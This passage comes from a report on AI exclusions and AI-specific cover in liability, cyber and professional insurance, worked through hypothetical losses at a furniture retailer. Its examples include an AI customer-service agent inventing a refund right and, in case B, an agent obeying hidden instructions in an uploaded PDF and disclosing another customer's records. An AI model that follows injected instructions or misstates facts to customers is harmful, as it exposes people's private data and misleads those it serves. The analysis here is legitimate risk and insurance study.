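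Other insurers' definitions are stranger. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", Gale reports. Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content rather than the system that creates it. Joseph Lam of Verisk told Gale that Verisk had limited its forms to generative AI because several customers thought it presented unique risks. Policies that use those forms may therefore still cover some well-known AI failures, such as discrimination by a conventional hiring model.

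### How far "arising out of" reaches

The words that connect AI to the loss matter as much as the definition of AI. Verisk's forms use "arising out of", which American courts often read broadly, though some read it more narrowly in an exclusion. Berkley adds "based upon" and "attributable to". Hamilton uses the broadest wording of the three, "in any way involving", with one of the narrower definitions of AI.

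AI doesn't have to be the only cause of a loss for the exclusion to apply. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even though the builder's staff had checked and approved the drawing. Human review is a standard precaution in AI governance, but under this reading it would not preserve the builder's cover.

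Consider three accidents at the furniture retailer:

- Its AI agent tells a customer to drill into a wall where there is a cable, and the customer gets an electric shock.
- An employee uses AI to draft an assembly leaflet and misses a mistake in it. The bookcase falls on somebody.
- AI plans a delivery route, and the driver carelessly reverses into a customer's gate.

The CG 40 47 exclusion clearly applies to the first accident and probably to the second. It should not apply to the third, because the driver could have hit a gate on any route. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers at Pillsbury, notes that courts have found coverage where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct. An insurer might still argue that the exclusion applies, since the van would not have been at that gate without the AI.

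The Verisk forms also do not specify who must have used the AI for the exclusion to apply. If a customer is hurt after following ChatGPT's bad advice on assembling a retailer's bookcase, the injury arguably arises out of generative AI, so the exclusion could apply even though the retailer never used the AI. A court might well find that result unreasonable. Berkley's exclusion is clearer because it applies to AI use "by any person or entity" and expressly includes a policyholder's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI.

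### Why following a framework does not restore cover

Suppose an employee of the retailer and its AI agent each give a customer the same wrong refund period. NIST's framework would treat the customer's loss as the same harm in both cases. A professional liability policy with Berkley's exclusion could cover the employee's mistake but would not cover the agent's. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* observes that businesses tend to think about the harm, while insurers may increasingly ask how it happened.

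The exclusion therefore avoids most of the disagreements between the frameworks. It doesn't matter whether prompt injection is a vulnerability or whether misinformation needs an attacker, because both involve AI. The three exclusions also make no exception for careful companies. A retailer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and thorough NIST records may be less likely to lose a lawsuit, but it pays the damages itself if it loses one that falls within the exclusion.

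Berkley's exclusion even applies to some of the work that the frameworks recommend. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the full exclusion, which lists inadequate AI policies and training, statements about the company's assessment of AI risks, and violations of laws that regulate AI. If shareholders sued a company for misdescribing the results of its NIST risk assessment, a directors' and officers' policy with this exclusion might not cover the claim.

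Classification still matters under the insuring agreement. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim. A software defect would probably fall under technology errors-and-omissions insurance, a biased hiring decision under employment practices insurance, and a data leak under a cyber policy. One AI system could lead to all three claims, so the lawyer who drafts the complaint has some influence over which insurer, if any, has to pay.

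### Attacks and errors under a cyber policy

Cyber policies are currently the most dependable source of cover for AI losses, according to Fenwick, and some insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover AI-enabled attacks. But many parts of a cyber policy apply only after a security failure or unauthorised access. The policy should cover the retailer if criminals steal its customer database, but those parts would not apply if its agent invents a refund right. The security lists leave a similar gap because they also focus on attackers.

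Prompt injection is somewhere in between. In case B, a stranger uploaded a PDF with hidden instructions, and the agent displayed another customer's records. The retailer would call this unauthorised access, since the stranger had no right to see the records. The insurer could reply that the agent had permission to read them and that the stranger used the upload button as intended.

American courts have faced a similar problem in crime insurance, where they have disagreed about what counts as "computer fraud". In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), criminals used a phone call and an email to trick a company into paying the wrong bank account. A federal appeals court ruled that the loss wasn't covered because the email was only incidental to the fraud. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court ruled that the loss was covered because the criminals had manipulated the email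 system to disguise the sender. An injection that changes how an AI agent behaves looks closer to *Medidata*, though the result would depend on the policy's wording.

The retailer may not need to win that argument, because many cyber policies separately cover the wrongful disclosure of personal data, whether or not anyone attacked the system. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, by the insurer Chubb, similarly describes a chatbot that leaks personal information as "still a cyber/privacy incident". It adds that wrong advice from a model may still be an errors-and-omissions loss.

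### How many insurers exclude AI

Insurers have filed AI exclusions with state regulators very quickly, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain one. The largest count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. There had been none in mid-2025. Of the 4,078, 2,369 (58 per cent) were already in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, 2026).

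A later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), cites the same 2,369 records, but its headline refers to them as policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, so 60 such insurers would create 2,400 records even if none had used the form in a policy. The number of policies with the exclusion could be far higher or lower. The article also reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed Verisk's forms or their own equivalents by April.

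A filing gives an insurer permission to use a form, but the insurer may keep the form in reserve or add it only to risky customers' policies, as *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains. The article, from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, summarises research on the first months of 2026 by Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings. Seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the generative AI filings. About 40 per cent of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's main policy has reached its limit. A company could therefore have AI cover for the first $1 million of a loss and none above that.

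Regulators had approved over 41 per cent of the filings and rejected less than 1 per cent, for reasons that included overly broad language, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws. Regulators review the wording before anyone has tried to apply it to a loss, so the low rejection rate doesn't show that the other filings are clear.

Predictions about adoption vary. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, expected 95 per cent of insurers to use Verisk's exclusions immediately, but stands to gain from their spread. Lam did not yet know how many insurers were adopting the forms, according to a Claims Journal article republished by Carrier Management. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) describes most insurers as still silent on AI in September. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that a partner at the law firm Clyde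 & Co expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of adoption.

No court appears to have decided how broadly one of these exclusions applies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Claims Journal that there was no bellwether case yet, and in December Lyons was still writing about future disputes. McMullin expects the first to involve directors' and officers' or errors-and-omissions policies.

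### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell the AI cover that others are removing. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure, which is mainly a performance guarantee. If a developer promises that its software will detect 95 per cent of defective parts and it detects only 88 per cent, the insurance can fund the compensation the developer owes. Munich Re first examines the model to estimate how likely a shortfall is. Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's insurance market in London, began by evaluating AI models and also uses such evaluations when it insures them. Both mainly insure what NIST calls validity and reliability, so they can cover a loss even if nobody attacked the system.

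Testudo, which also works through Lloyd's, designed its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, such as a retailer with a customer-service chatbot. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists what it covers:

- a third party's financial loss from errors or misstatements in AI output
- defamation and infringement of intellectual property
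- bodily injury and property damage from relying on, or interacting with, AI output
- unintentional disclosure of protected information in AI output

At its launch, Testudo would not insure developers or companies that customise a foundation model to build their own application. The furniture retailer might qualify, but its software supplier probably wouldn't. Testudo also promised not to require invasive, time-consuming audits. Instead it tracks AI lawsuits, which gives it information about how often companies get sued but much less about whether a particular chatbot works.

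A newer entrant, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, relies on certification. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, bought a policy covering hallucinations, unauthorised actions and data privacy problems. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the insurance is backed by AIUC-1, a certification of an agent's safety, reliability and security. This is the clearest link so far between a published AI standard and an insurance policy. But the company behind the standard also has an interest in selling the insurance, and nobody has published enough claims data to show that certified agents cause fewer losses.

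#### Do underwriters reward good governance?

Underwriters, the staff who decide whether to insure a company and at what price, are starting to ask about AI governance. Shumaker expects questions about approved uses, testing, human review and monitoring, and thinks the answers may affect prices and exclusions. Chubb advises buyers to document their AI governance before renewal. Neither mentions a fixed discount for following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the OWASP list, nor do the published descriptions of Testudo's and ElevenLabs' policies. A lower premium may therefore not cover the cost of getting certified.

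Following a framework could still help a company obtain cover. Insuraviews predicts that insurers will divide AI exclusions into blanket exclusions and those that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use". Under the second kind, payment could depend on whether the company has an inventory of its AI systems and a record of tests. Companies that follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 produce such records. A list of attack techniques would be less useful.

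An insurer may also try to cancel a policy if answers on the application were false. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void. A retailer that says on its application that it follows the NIST framework, but never tests its AI agent, could face the same problem after a loss.

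### Correlated losses and overbroad exclusions

The insurers' best argument concerns losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a €100,000 loss. It should expect ten losses a year, totalling €1 million. If the losses are independent, it would see more than 20 in a year less than once in 500 years, so €2 million is nearly always enough.

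Now suppose that all 1,000 retailers use the same model, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a faulty update making every agent fail at once. The expected loss is still €1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other. It needs fifty times as much money in reserve for the same average loss. In a smaller example from Lyons, one badly calibrated inspection system passes a whole production run of defective goods and causes thousands of identical claims.

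Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. An insurer that covered 300 companies for a year without an AI claim still couldn't be confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent, because at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no claims. Gallagher, using Testudo's data, counted 137 per cent more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, so a rate estimated from 2024 cases would have been far too low for 2025. Lam argues that without exclusions some underwriters would refuse to insure such companies.

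These are good reasons to limit cover for widespread failures, but they don't justify excluding every isolated mistake. Chubb's approach fits the problem better. *AI Exclusions* (Harrington, 2026) reports that Chubb covers some AI losses but excludes incidents that cause widespread losses simultaneously. The retailer could then insure against ordinary losses, but would still have no cover in the worst case.

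Harrington criticises Berkley's exclusion by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers". Nobody would buy a policy that excluded any loss involving a computer, and AI is becoming almost as common. Policyholders can argue that an exclusion this broad makes the cover *illusory*, meaning that it removes nearly all the protection the policy promised. The argument is strong for a company whose whole business is AI, but weaker for a furniture shop, where most accidents still involve vans, ladders and wet floors.

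Older policies may also help policyholders, because courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered the risk, according to Policyholder Pulse. PropertyCasualty360 describes Verisk's forms as clarifying that the standard policy was never written with generative AI in mind, but it also says that attaching them will generally reduce coverage. A policyholder's lawyer could cite the second statement to argue that the standard policy covered some generative AI risks without the forms.

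Companies that buy several policies can still have gaps in their cover, because each policy may cover a different part of an AI loss and exclude the rest, and specialist policies may not cover what remains. QBE, for example, covers fines under the EU AI Act only up to 2.5 per cent of the policy limit. With a €10 million limit, that is €250,000, while the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules can be €15 million or more. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" insurer (one licensed by the state) offers contractors a replacement for the cover that Verisk's forms remove. By contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale when insurers excluded cyber risks.

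### Insurance for cases A, B and C

Suppose the furniture retailer has American-style policies. Its general liability policy includes CG 40 47, its cyber policy covers security failures and privacy breaches, and its professional liability policy doesn't mention AI. It also has an AI policy with the cover that Testudo describes.

| Policy | Case A: invented refund right | Case B: disclosed records | Case C: unequal payments |
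|---|---|---|---|
| General liability with CG 40 47 | No, because there is no injury or property damage | Probably not, because CG 40 47 excludes a privacy claim arising out of generative AI | No, unless the policy covers discrimination, and then CG 40 47 may exclude it |
| Cyber | Probably not, because nobody breached security or privacy | Probably yes | Probably not |
| Professional liability | Possibly, if customer service counts as an insured service | Possibly, but many policies leave data breaches to cyber insurance | Uncertain, because many policies exclude discrimination |
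| AI-specific | Probably yes, as a financial loss from a misstatement | Probably yes, as an unintentional disclosure | Uncertain, because the listed cover does not mention discrimination |

If the professional liability policy included Berkley's exclusion, all three answers in that row would be no. In case A, even the AI insurer could argue that a refund the retailer promised is an ordinary business debt, not damages. The customer's €400 resale loss is easier to describe as damages than the full €900 price.

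CG 40 47 makes no difference to case A. It matters much more if the heater's chatbot causes a burn, because it removes bodily injury cover that the manufacturer would otherwise have had. The manufacturer would have to pay the claim itself unless it had bought AI cover. If it went bankrupt, the injured customer might receive little or nothing.

There would be another gap in coverage if the stalker in case B used the leaked address to injure the customer. CG 40 47 would probably exclude the claim, and cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury. Testudo covers injuries that result from relying on, or interacting with, AI output. The customer did neither, so the retailer would have to argue that the stalker's reliance on the output was enough.
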